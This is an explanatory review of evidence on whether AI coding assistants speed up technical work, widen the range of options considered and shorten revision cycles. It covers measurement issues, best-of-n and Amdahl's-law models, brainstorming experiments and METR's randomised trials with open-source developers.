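# Speed, Range of Options and Iterative Refinement as Benefits of AI Assistants in Technical Work

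## What the three benefits are and how they are measured

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer questions, suggest or write pieces of work, and revise them on request. Software developers were among the first to use these programs at work, and scientists, product developers and design engineers now use them too. People who recommend them for technical work tend to claim that an assistant gets parts of the job done faster, offers more alternatives to choose from, and shortens the cycle of trying, checking and revising. The word "productivity" often covers all three claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other two.

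Suppose an online shop's order-history page takes eight seconds to load. The engineer on duty traces the delay to a database query that reads all forty million orders to find one customer's. Working alone, she thinks of adding an index, which, like the index of a book, lets the database go straight to the right rows. She builds one on a test copy, times the page, finds that it still takes three seconds, and looks at the problem again.

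With a colleague, the same afternoon starts with ten minutes of explaining. The colleague asks why the page loads every order since 2015 when most customers only want the last few, and suggests fetching twenty at a time. He also remembers that the team tried an index on that table last year and it slowed down recording new orders.

With an AI assistant, she pastes in the query and gets five proposals within a minute: the index, fetching fewer rows, keeping recent results in memory, storing a summary for each customer, and moving old orders to a separate table. She asks for the code for the first, tries it, pastes back the new timing and asks for a revision. The answers don't reflect last year's trouble with the index unless she mentions it or the assistant has access to a record of it.

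### Telling the benefits apart

Speed is measured by how long a user takes to get a working fix. Range is the number of options she considers before choosing one, where an option is a distinct way of solving the problem. Fetching twenty orders at a time and fetching twenty-five count as the same option. Iterative refinement takes place over repeated iteration cycles, in which she produces a version, checks it and decides what to change. An assistant might shorten the cycles, make room for more of them, or give her better information in each.

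An assistant can deliver one of these benefits without the others. If the engineer has already settled on an index and the assistant types the statement for her, she saves a few minutes but considers no new options. If it lists five options and she adds the index anyway, she has had a wider range to choose from, but the page loads no faster than it would have. A longer list could even lead to a slower page, since it also contains more ways to choose badly. Refinement is the easiest benefit to miss. If she has only an afternoon and the assistant helps her finish six rounds of testing instead of two, measuring her time would show no gain, even though the page may now load in half a second instead of three.

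Barke, James and Polikarpova made a related distinction in 2023 between acceleration, where programmers know the next step and want it done sooner, and exploration, where they are unsure and look for possible approaches. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes the distinction as still influential. A programmer may do both within an hour using the same tool.

"More options" can also refer to one person or to many. Individual range is the number of distinct options one worker considers before choosing, and collective diversity is how much different workers' solutions differ from one another. If engineers at a hundred shops ask the same assistant about the same slow page, each may consider five options instead of two, yet all may choose the same database index. Researchers call this fall in collective diversity homogenization. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One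 Taste?*, treat diversity as a property of a population rather than of any single work in it, so one outlier among ninety-nine near-copies does not make the whole set diverse.

Measuring range takes judgement, because someone has to decide when two solutions count as the same. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had two researchers agree on the main idea of each program that participants wrote, then rate its originality among solutions to the same task. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the categories that a set of ideas covers, and the distinct combinations of categories, separately from the number of ideas, since ten ideas can all fall into one category.

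The other common method uses a model to turn each solution into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that solutions with similar content get similar lists. Researchers then calculate how far apart the solutions are, often from the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they do not. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) defines the diversity of a set of ideas as this kind of distance. Saghi and colleagues also used it, with lists of 1,024 numbers, but excluded incorrect solutions because wrong answers differ from everything else and would make a group look more inventive than it was. Distances between different people's finished solutions measure only collective diversity, not how many options each person considered and dropped.

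To measure refinement, researchers have to observe people as they work. Saghi and colleagues recorded screens and speech and sorted participants' actions into eight kinds, including reading, thinking up ideas, editing, running the code and prompting the assistant. Boussioux and colleagues went second by second through recordings of people building websites as they requested a version, looked at it and requested a change. Researchers can use such recordings to count the rounds and time each one, but someone has to grade the versions separately to determine whether the later ones were better.

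### Speed gain and value gain

A speed gain is how much less time a fixed task takes with AI, which is easy to measure. A value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they take on. The two differ because people change what they work on when they get a faster tool.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests (code changes submitted for colleagues to review before they join the shared code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

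- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight. 8/6 is a gain of 33 percent.
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI. 12/8 is a gain of 50 percent.
- The gain in value lies between the two, and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41 percent.

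The ordering holds in general if people divide their time to get the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. Those are strong conditions, and METR acknowledges that the order could be reversed in practice. For output with a natural unit, such as profit or number of papers, METR uses a simpler definition of value gain in a technical companion note: the amount with AI divided by the amount without it.

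The gap grows when AI lets someone do a task in almost no time. In a survey report from the same month, METR (2026) describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it matters little to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI. So workers who answer the question "how long would this week's work have taken you without AI?" are giving the figure most favorable to AI of the three, even if they remember their hours perfectly.

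Company records and code repositories usually contain counts rather than either quantity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, arrange the usual counts in a hierarchy that runs from lines of code to files, commits (bundles of related changes that a developer saves together), pull requests, projects and finally released software. Each step up takes further effort, including review and coordination, so a count from the lower levels is weak evidence about how much software is released. *EngThrive* (2026) similarly points out that more pull requests need not mean more value or fewer incidents.

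*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) treats task time, like lines of code, as only a partial proxy for productivity. It maps studies onto the SPACE framework, whose five dimensions are satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. An assistant could plausibly raise one of these and lower another.

### Inline suggestion, chat and agents

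"AI" in a study's title can refer to very different tools. With inline suggestion, an engineer starts typing a line of code and the editor offers the rest, which she accepts or ignores. In chat, she describes a problem, gets back an explanation or a block of code, then copies the code into her files and runs it herself. A coding agent reads the existing code, plans a change, edits files, runs tests and revises its work based on the results, which is roughly how *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) defines the term. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish these tools mainly by who executes the work. The developer does so when using inline and chat tools, but an agent executes the work itself while the developer specifies and verifies it.

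The form of the tool affects which benefit a study can detect. Inline suggestion mostly speeds up a step that the engineer has already chosen. Chat makes it easy to ask for alternatives, if she thinks to. An agent goes through many iteration cycles by itself, leaving the engineer one longer cycle of reading the finished change and deciding whether to accept it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) also lists browser-based builders such as Lovable, which produce a whole web application from a description. Boussioux and colleagues note that Lovable returns one finished design for each request, with no alternatives to compare it against.

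The tools have changed a great deal since 2023. GitHub Copilot became generally available as an inline tool in June 2022, ChatGPT followed that November, and by September 2023 chat had moved into code editors. The assistants of mid-2023 could not open a second file or run a test unprompted. According to Quispe and Xu, the best model of that time resolved 1.96 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 resolved more than 70 percent of a human-validated set.

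Agents reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025. At first, developers supervised them in the editor. From May 2025, developers could also assign a task to an agent on a remote machine and come back later to a pull request. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that by late 2026 agents were opening pull requests in the background and developers were checking fewer of the agents' individual actions.

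METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR added GPT-5 in August 2025, with an estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

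A 2023 study provides evidence about inline suggestions or chat, and about weaker models than today's. *Programming by Chat* (2026) notes that research on the early inline tools looked mostly at single exchanges over short spans of code, so it provides little evidence about refinement over many rounds. A product's name does not show how it was used, because the same agent may wait for approval of every change or work unattended in the cloud.

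Not everyone has moved from chatbots to agents, so evidence about chat still describes the way many people outside software work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sharp rise in weekly use of OpenAI's agent Codex over the first half of 2026, though Codex still had far fewer users than ChatGPT. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research and 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

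### Comparison baselines

The size of a gain depends on what the assistant is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer needs 90 minutes to fix the page with no outside help, 50 with web search, 30 with a colleague beside her and 30 with an assistant. The assistant saves two thirds of the time compared with no help, 40 percent compared with web search and none compared with the colleague. However, the shop pays for an hour of work when two people spend 30 minutes each, but only for half an hour, plus the subscription, when the engineer uses the assistant.

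Saghi and colleagues used the strictest baseline, giving participants without the assistant only a code editor, with no web access or documentation. This isolates what the assistant contributes, but hardly anyone chooses to work this way. Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues, 2024) described using Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), official documentation, Reddit and their own colleagues. A gain over an editor alone will usually overstate the gain over an editor plus these sources.

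The baseline matters at least as much for range. A web search also turns up alternatives, and the colleague at the shop contributed a memory of last year's index, which no general source contains. A study that compares people using AI with people working alone cannot show whether the benefit comes from AI or from having any second source of ideas.

The baseline has also changed over time. Quispe and Xu study developers who adopted an agent from April 2025 onward, when chat assistants had been available for more than two years, so their "before" period already includes chat. Demirer and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because many developers who look like non-users in public data use AI privately. They matched each adopter with a comparable developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. This reduces hidden AI use in the comparison group, but it also means that other changes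 during the year can affect the results.

### Four statistical terms

Engineers who choose to use AI may be more motivated than those who don't, or have different work, so a difference in their results may not be due to AI. A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance. With enough of either, the two groups are similar in other respects, and researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to AI. In some experiments, everyone works both with and without AI. Half of Saghi and colleagues' participants started with the assistant and half without, so that practice and tiredness would not favour either condition.

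The standard deviation measures how far scores in a group typically spread around the average. If engineers take an average of 60 minutes on the slow page, with a standard deviation of 20, and their times follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them finish in 40 to 80 minutes. Researchers use standard deviations as a common unit to compare minutes saved on a query with marks gained on a product design. Saving 10 minutes would be half a standard deviation, enough to make an average engineer faster than about 69 percent of the group without AI.

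If a trial with thirty engineers were repeated with another thirty, the estimate would be somewhat different. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. Researchers usually construct it so that 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. An interval from 5 percent slower to 25 percent faster is compatible with either a useful gain or none. Intervals can be very wide. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

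A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Randomisation does not remove it, because only the people and tasks that enter the study can be randomised. In a February update on its trials with open-source developers, METR (2026) reported that a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, and that 30 to 50 percent were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was losing the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most, which would tend to lower its estimate of AI's benefit.

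Survey results can also be distorted. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers replied, and they had to estimate how they would have fared without AI, which is hard to do accurately. In repository data, an effect can look like a cause. Quispe and Xu describe a developer who decides to write an application in Rust, a programming language new to her, and installs a coding agent for that reason. The data show her starting to use both in the same month, so an analyst may credit the agent with a decision she had already made.

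## Why more options and faster cycles should help in theory

In the slow order page example, the engineer could have many reasonable fixes to try. Suppose the page's load time after a fix averages three seconds, with a standard deviation of one second. If she tries one fix at random, she should expect a load time of three seconds. If she tries two and keeps the faster one, she should expect about 2.4 seconds, and if she keeps the fastest of ten, about 1.5. She gains because she can discard the slower fixes, even though the fixes themselves are no better than before.

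### The best of several options

This is the best-of-n model. It assumes that the values of the options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the worker keeps the best of n. On average, the winner then lies m(n) standard deviations above the mean. No exact formula exists for m(n), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives values from numerical integration:

| Independent options, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
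|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, m(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The second option adds more than half a standard deviation, while the tenth adds about a twentieth.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, apply this kind of model to new products. They argue that most companies would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 terrible ones than a hundred decent ones. In their model, the result depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much that quality varies, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad. More variation usually helps because the company can ignore the failures. Ignoring failures is easier with product sketches than with changes to a live database, where an undetected bad option can do a lot of damage.

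The table also assumes that the options are independent. The assistant's five proposals for fixing the slow page count as distinct options, but they all depend on the database being the cause of the delay. If the cause is in the customer's browser, all five will fail.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the values of any two options, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Each option's value then has a part that all the options share, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1−ρ. Choosing cannot improve the shared part, since every option has it. The engineer can only select on the part that differs, whose standard deviation is √(1−ρ) times the original:

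expected gain = m(n) × √(1−ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between AI options, the best of ten is expected to be 1.54 × 0.45, or 0.69, standard deviations better than the average option. The best of three independent options is expected to be 0.85 better. Even a hundred AI options at that correlation give 1.12, slightly less than five independent ones.

A correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. *ESPO (2026)*, a paper on a method for improving language model prompts, reports a measured correlation from a related setting. A single model proposed candidate prompts using four strategies, and the researchers compared which of 500 test questions were answered correctly with each prompt. The average correlation was 0.48. Under the same √(1−ρ) discount, which the paper also applies, ten options are worth a little more than four independent ones. But this figure describes success on test questions,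 and the strategies were meant to differ, so an engineer who types "give me five ideas" may well get more similar options.

*When More Sampling Hurts (2026)* includes a harsher discount, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), by which ten samples at ρ = 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent ones. The formula measures how precisely repeated samples estimate a model's mean score. It would understate the value of keeping the best of the ten, for which they are worth between two and three independent samples. The paper's advice to vary the prompts or mix models instead of drawing more samples still applies to someone choosing among a model's answers. Taking the most common answer can give worse results with more samples, because if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, more samples make it more likely to be chosen.

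### Judging the options

The engineer can time each fix on a test copy, so she can see which is fastest. She can only guess which will be easiest to maintain in two years. Let r be the correlation between her judgement and the true differences between the options. If the option she likes best looks one standard deviation above average, it really lies only r standard deviations above, so

expected gain = m(n) × √(1−ρ) × r

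With r = 0.5, the ten AI options give a gain of 0.34 instead of 0.69. Improving her judgement helps far more here than lengthening the list, because doubling r doubles the gain, while going from ten options to twenty raises it by only about a fifth.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail (2026)* gives an example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice random, for an expected quality of 0.74. The second judge might still look accurate overall, because its scores can separate good work from bad across different tasks, but picking the best answer depends only on how it ranks answers within a single task.

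People can be poor judges of their own ideas. Girotra and colleagues had 44 students from a product design course invent sports and dormitory products in groups of four, then rank their own ideas. Larger panels of business students and potential customers rated the same ideas. The correlation between the groups' rankings and the panels' ratings was below 0.2. At r = 0.2, ten independent options give a gain of 0.31, which is less than the gain from two options with perfect judgement. But the students were ranking fifty-word descriptions that they couldn't test. Engineers should be able to judge code much better because they can run it.

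The winner also tends to look better than it is. Suppose ten fixes are equally fast, but each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of half a second. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the apparent winner will look about 0.77 seconds faster than it is, on average. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise (2026)* proves an upper bound that doesn't require normal errors. If M options have errors that are not negatively correlated with each other, the largest error averages at most (M−1)/M × √V, where V is the sum of the error variances. In this example, the bound is 1.42 seconds. An engineer who picks a fix from ten noisy timings should time it again before reporting the speedup.

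### Faster cycles

Now suppose the engineer's iteration cycle takes 60 minutes: 40 to produce a version, 10 waiting for tests to run, and 10 to check the result. She completes eight cycles in an eight-hour day. If an assistant makes producing a version ten times faster, that step drops from 40 minutes to 4 and the whole cycle to 24, so she can complete 20 cycles a day, 2.5 times as many as before.

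The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is two thirds and s is 10. Even if producing took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 3, because 20 minutes of waiting and checking would remain. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute, but dinner is ready only 23 percent sooner.

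The formula assumes that the other steps take the same time with AI, but they may not. The engineer might need longer to check code that she did not write. If checking grows from 10 minutes to 30, each cycle takes 44 minutes and she completes only about 11 a day, which loses about nine of the twelve extra cycles.

A blog post about the study by Demirer and colleagues applies Amdahl's law to AI coding, treating human review as the step that does not speed up. The post uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-written code and human work, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from zero (they must come in fixed proportions) to infinity (either will do). With a value this low, a shortage of human review limits output no matter how much code AI writes.

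Coding agents loosen one assumption of the cycle model, since the engineer can start a second fix while the first is running. If all the producing and waiting happens while she checks other fixes, only her checking time limits how many she can finish. In an eight-hour day she could do at most 48 ten-minute checks or 16 half-hour ones, and only if she did nothing else and lost no time switching between problems.

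How much are the extra cycles worth? Plant and livestock breeders have a formula for a similar problem. As *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* sets it out, the expected improvement per year is

iσr / t

where i is the intensity of selection, σ the genetic standard deviation, r the accuracy of selection and t the length of a breeding cycle. If breeders kept only the best candidate, i would be m(n), so this is the best-of-n formula divided by cycle time. By analogy, going from 60-minute to 24-minute cycles should make the page improve 2.5 times as fast.

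But that only holds while each round offers the same spread of possible improvements and the engineer judges them equally well. Once the page loads in a fifth of a second, there is little left to gain. Hurried checking can also cancel the benefit of shorter rounds, because halving both r and t leaves the rate of improvement unchanged.

### Prototyping experiments before AI

Design researchers tested some of this on people before language models existed. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) gave participants a design task under tight time limits and let only some of them go through several rounds. Those who iterated did better.

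It also matters whether people refine one design at a time or make several before getting feedback. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, asked 33 people, mostly students, to design a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, and received three written comments on each prototype. The 17 people in the serial group got comments after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before they saw any comments, then two more before the next batch. Both groups had the same amount of time.

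The researchers ran the final ads on MySpace for 15 days. In the first five days, the site showed each group's ads about 80,000 times, and the parallel ads got 44 clicks while the serial ads got 26. Over the whole campaign, the parallel ads got 445 clicks per million showings and the serial ads got 398. Magazine editors and advertising professionals gave the parallel ads an average score of 24.4 out of 50 and the serial ads 21.7.

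These are modest differences from a small experiment. Dow and colleagues report that the 15-day gap is statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for participants' creativity scores. On the click totals alone, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Chance would produce the early gap less often.

The parallel group's prototypes were also more varied, as best-of-n reasoning would suggest. Outside raters scored the similarity within each person's set at 2.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the serial group. But variety did not predict clicks or ratings, and people with design experience made better ads from less varied prototypes. So variety may not be why the parallel group did better, and they may instead have learned more by comparing comments on several designs at once. They also took criticism better. Eight of the 17 serial participants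 described the feedback as negative, while none of the parallel participants did.

Some serial participants described picking an idea and improving it until the end. Researchers call this design fixation, which means sticking to an early idea or example and failing to consider others. An AI assistant could make it worse. A user who asks for one version and then requests a change to it is still prototyping in series, only faster. The same user could instead ask for three versions and compare them before requesting changes.

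*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports similar results from an engineering task, in which participants in the parallel condition explored more widely and had greater design success. When surveyed afterwards, participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so workers' own accounts of what helped them may be unreliable.

In a follow-up, Dow and colleagues varied the quality of the feedback. Thirty people each made three prototypes and a final ad, and received comments chosen for their design, comments chosen at random, or no comments. The final ads drew 203, 157 and 179 clicks respectively, from about 49,500 showings per group. Judged by clicks, random comments seem to have been worse than no comments, although expert raters slightly preferred the ads made with random comments. Chosen comments did best on both measures. A faster cycle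 helps only if the check at the end of it gives information about the current version.

### What colleagues add, and what they cost

Much of the evidence on thinking with other people comes from brainstorming. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed that the average person could come up with twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, experimenters compare the number of ideas from a group talking together with the number from as many people working apart, after combining the separate lists and removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working apart produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used pairs, showed no difference, so an engineer may lose few ideas by talking to a single colleague.

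Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause. The leading explanation was production blocking, which means that people have to wait because only one can speak at a time. They gave 60 students, in sets of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some met face to face and some worked alone. Others sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking.

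| Condition | Different ideas per set of four |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, even for people who could not hear anyone else. Talk filled only 73 percent of the face-to-face sessions, so people did not simply run out of time. The figures are rough because each condition had only three sets, but the gap is very large.

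In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it disrupts thinking. They tested this by simulating such delays for individuals at computer terminals. If they are right, an assistant that takes several minutes to answer could also interrupt a user's thinking, depending on what the user does in the meantime.

Fear of judgement is the other familiar explanation for why groups do badly. Students working alone produced about 26 ideas per topic instead of 47 when Diehl and Stroebe told them that judges were listening or that classmates would later watch a recording. But if group members already feel judged, an outside audience should hurt lone workers more than groups. The next experiment found no significant difference in how much the audience hurt them, and Diehl and Stroebe concluded that fear was probably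 a minor cause. Their sample was small, however. Brainstorming rules also forbid criticism, so an engineer who has to admit to her manager that she doesn't understand indexes may have more to fear than the students did.

Using an assistant, like working alone, spares a worker from waiting her turn to speak in a group, and probably from some of the embarrassment of sharing ideas there. The brainstorming results therefore give no reason to expect an assistant to do better than a worker who writes her own list first.

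Girotra and colleagues ran half of their sessions in a "hybrid" format, in which students worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Four people produced about 28 ideas this way, compared with 12 when they spent all thirty minutes together. The five best ideas were also better, with an average business value of 6.03 on a ten-point scale, against 5.18. But when the groups picked their own top five, the hybrid groups failed to choose their better ideas and lost the advantage. Their picks scored 4.63, against 4.77 for the other groups, a difference that was not significant.

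A colleague can contribute much besides new ideas. The one who remembered last year's trouble with the index added no option, but he made the engineer less likely to choose a bad one, which raised r in the formula. Colleagues with different experience can also lower ρ, because their suggestions are less likely to fail for the same reason.

With invented numbers, suppose her judgement has r = 0.4 and she has ten AI options with ρ = 0.8, so her expected gain is 0.28. If talking to the colleague raises r to 0.7, her expected gain from the same ten options rises to 0.48. Without the colleague, she would need about 170 AI options to reach 0.48.

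Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports this. A 2009 patent study by Singh and Fleming, which Girotra and colleagues discuss, found that inventors who collaborated had fewer poor inventions and more very good ones than lone inventors, judged by later citations. The difference may partly reflect which inventors choose to collaborate, and a team also puts in more hours than one person. Kavadias and Sommer argue that brainstorming experiments make groups look bad because the problems they use are too simple to require a colleague's expertise.

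### Predictions

If these models are roughly right, most of the benefit from a wider range should come from the first few options. A worker with four similar suggestions should gain more from asking a different model or a person than from asking for six more. The benefit should also be larger when the options are easy to test. There is no benefit if the options all succeed or fail together, if she cannot tell which is better, or if she accepts the first suggestion without looking at the rest. If the most persuasive explanations tend to accompany the worst fixes, r is negative, and a longer list leads her to a worse choice.

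The average quality of the options also matters. With equal averages, the best of ten AI options at ρ = 0.8 is expected to be 0.16 standard deviations worse than the best of three independent ones, so the AI options are the better choice if their average is higher by more than that. If their average is lower, she may do better with two ideas of her own.

AI should speed up whole tasks much less than the individual steps it performs, and the gains should be largest on tasks that consist mostly of producing something. In the 60-minute cycle, the gain disappears if checking takes 46 minutes instead of 10. If producing had originally taken less of the hour, a smaller increase in checking time would erase the gain.

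Extra cycles should improve the result when each check is informative and the design still has room to improve. If the engineer stops at the first acceptable version, faster cycles save her time but don't improve quality. Extra cycles may also refine the wrong design. For example, twenty rounds of tuning a database index will not reveal that the page never needed to load every order since 2015.

An assistant should have the greatest advantage over a human colleague when the task is to produce a long list of options quickly, especially if the alternative is a meeting of four or more people. When the right choice depends on something nobody wrote down, the colleague should do best.

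## Randomised trials of speed on technical tasks

In the best-known early trial, the task was mostly writing code, where the cycle model predicts the largest gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Cui and colleagues later ran three field experiments in which developers with AI produced 26 percent more pull requests. Both studies used models weaker than GPT-4, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, also question how well these results reflect ordinary work.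 A basic web server probably resembles much of the code the models were trained on, and developers can raise their pull request count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

### METR's trial with open-source developers

Becker and colleagues at METR timed developers on jobs they would have done anyway. They recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, the participants had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

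Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still search the web, so the baseline was closer to normal working conditions than an editor alone. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI was allowed.

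The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The raw gap was 34 percent, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19 percent figure adjusts for this. The result is good evidence that AI did not give these developers a large speed gain, but the interval only just excludes zero, so the evidence about how much AI slowed them down is weaker.

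The developers themselves thought they had been faster. Take a task that needs 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 88 outside experts knew the design of the study, and Becker and colleagues offered them money for accurate forecasts. The experts' forecasts were still less accurate than the developers'.

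The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with how long tasks actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly because they did each task only once. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful. Easier work may feel quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

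### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test explanations one by one, so these findings are only suggestive.

Several obvious objections to the trial are among the six. Developers mostly used the best models available at the time. The team found only three cases of cheating in the 54 screen recordings it checked. Developers used AI in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where they could. Getting used to Cursor does not seem to have caused the slowdown, since people who worked in comparable editors under both conditions were slowed by 24 percent. Other ways of measuring the time and calculating the effect gave similar results.

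Familiarity with the code better explains the slowdown, which was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experts and on those they could do from memory. One participant who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another discovered a test function in the project through Cursor. But the assistant was little help on a specialised part of the code that a developer had maintained for years.

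Much of what these developers knew was also not written down. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no way to find out about. At the online shop, this kind of knowledge came from the colleague who remembered last year's trouble with the index. In METR's trial, the developers already had it, and it was hard to pass on to the assistant.

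The size of the projects probably made the tools less helpful, since developers reported that the tools made stray edits in large files. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of what Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand.

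In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI than when they didn't. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it, and they also had to write prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. If a 100-minute task stretches to 119 minutes, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Neither is large, but if a tool saves an expert only a little typing, a few extra minutes elsewhere can outweigh the saving.

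The developers did not have to use AI, so any who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism about AI as a separate cause of the slowdown.

The most interesting unresolved explanation is that people may have done more work on the tasks where they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of predicted work on those tasks. If the extra lines were useful tests or features, part of the extra time went into making a larger product. However, this explanation implies that developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less. Inexperience with Cursor is also hard to rule out. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but they could not test the effect of several hundred hours.

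The researchers limit the result to its setting. They expected that AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could reverse the result even for these developers.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, by which time agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original participants came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Between them they contributed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February:

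| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

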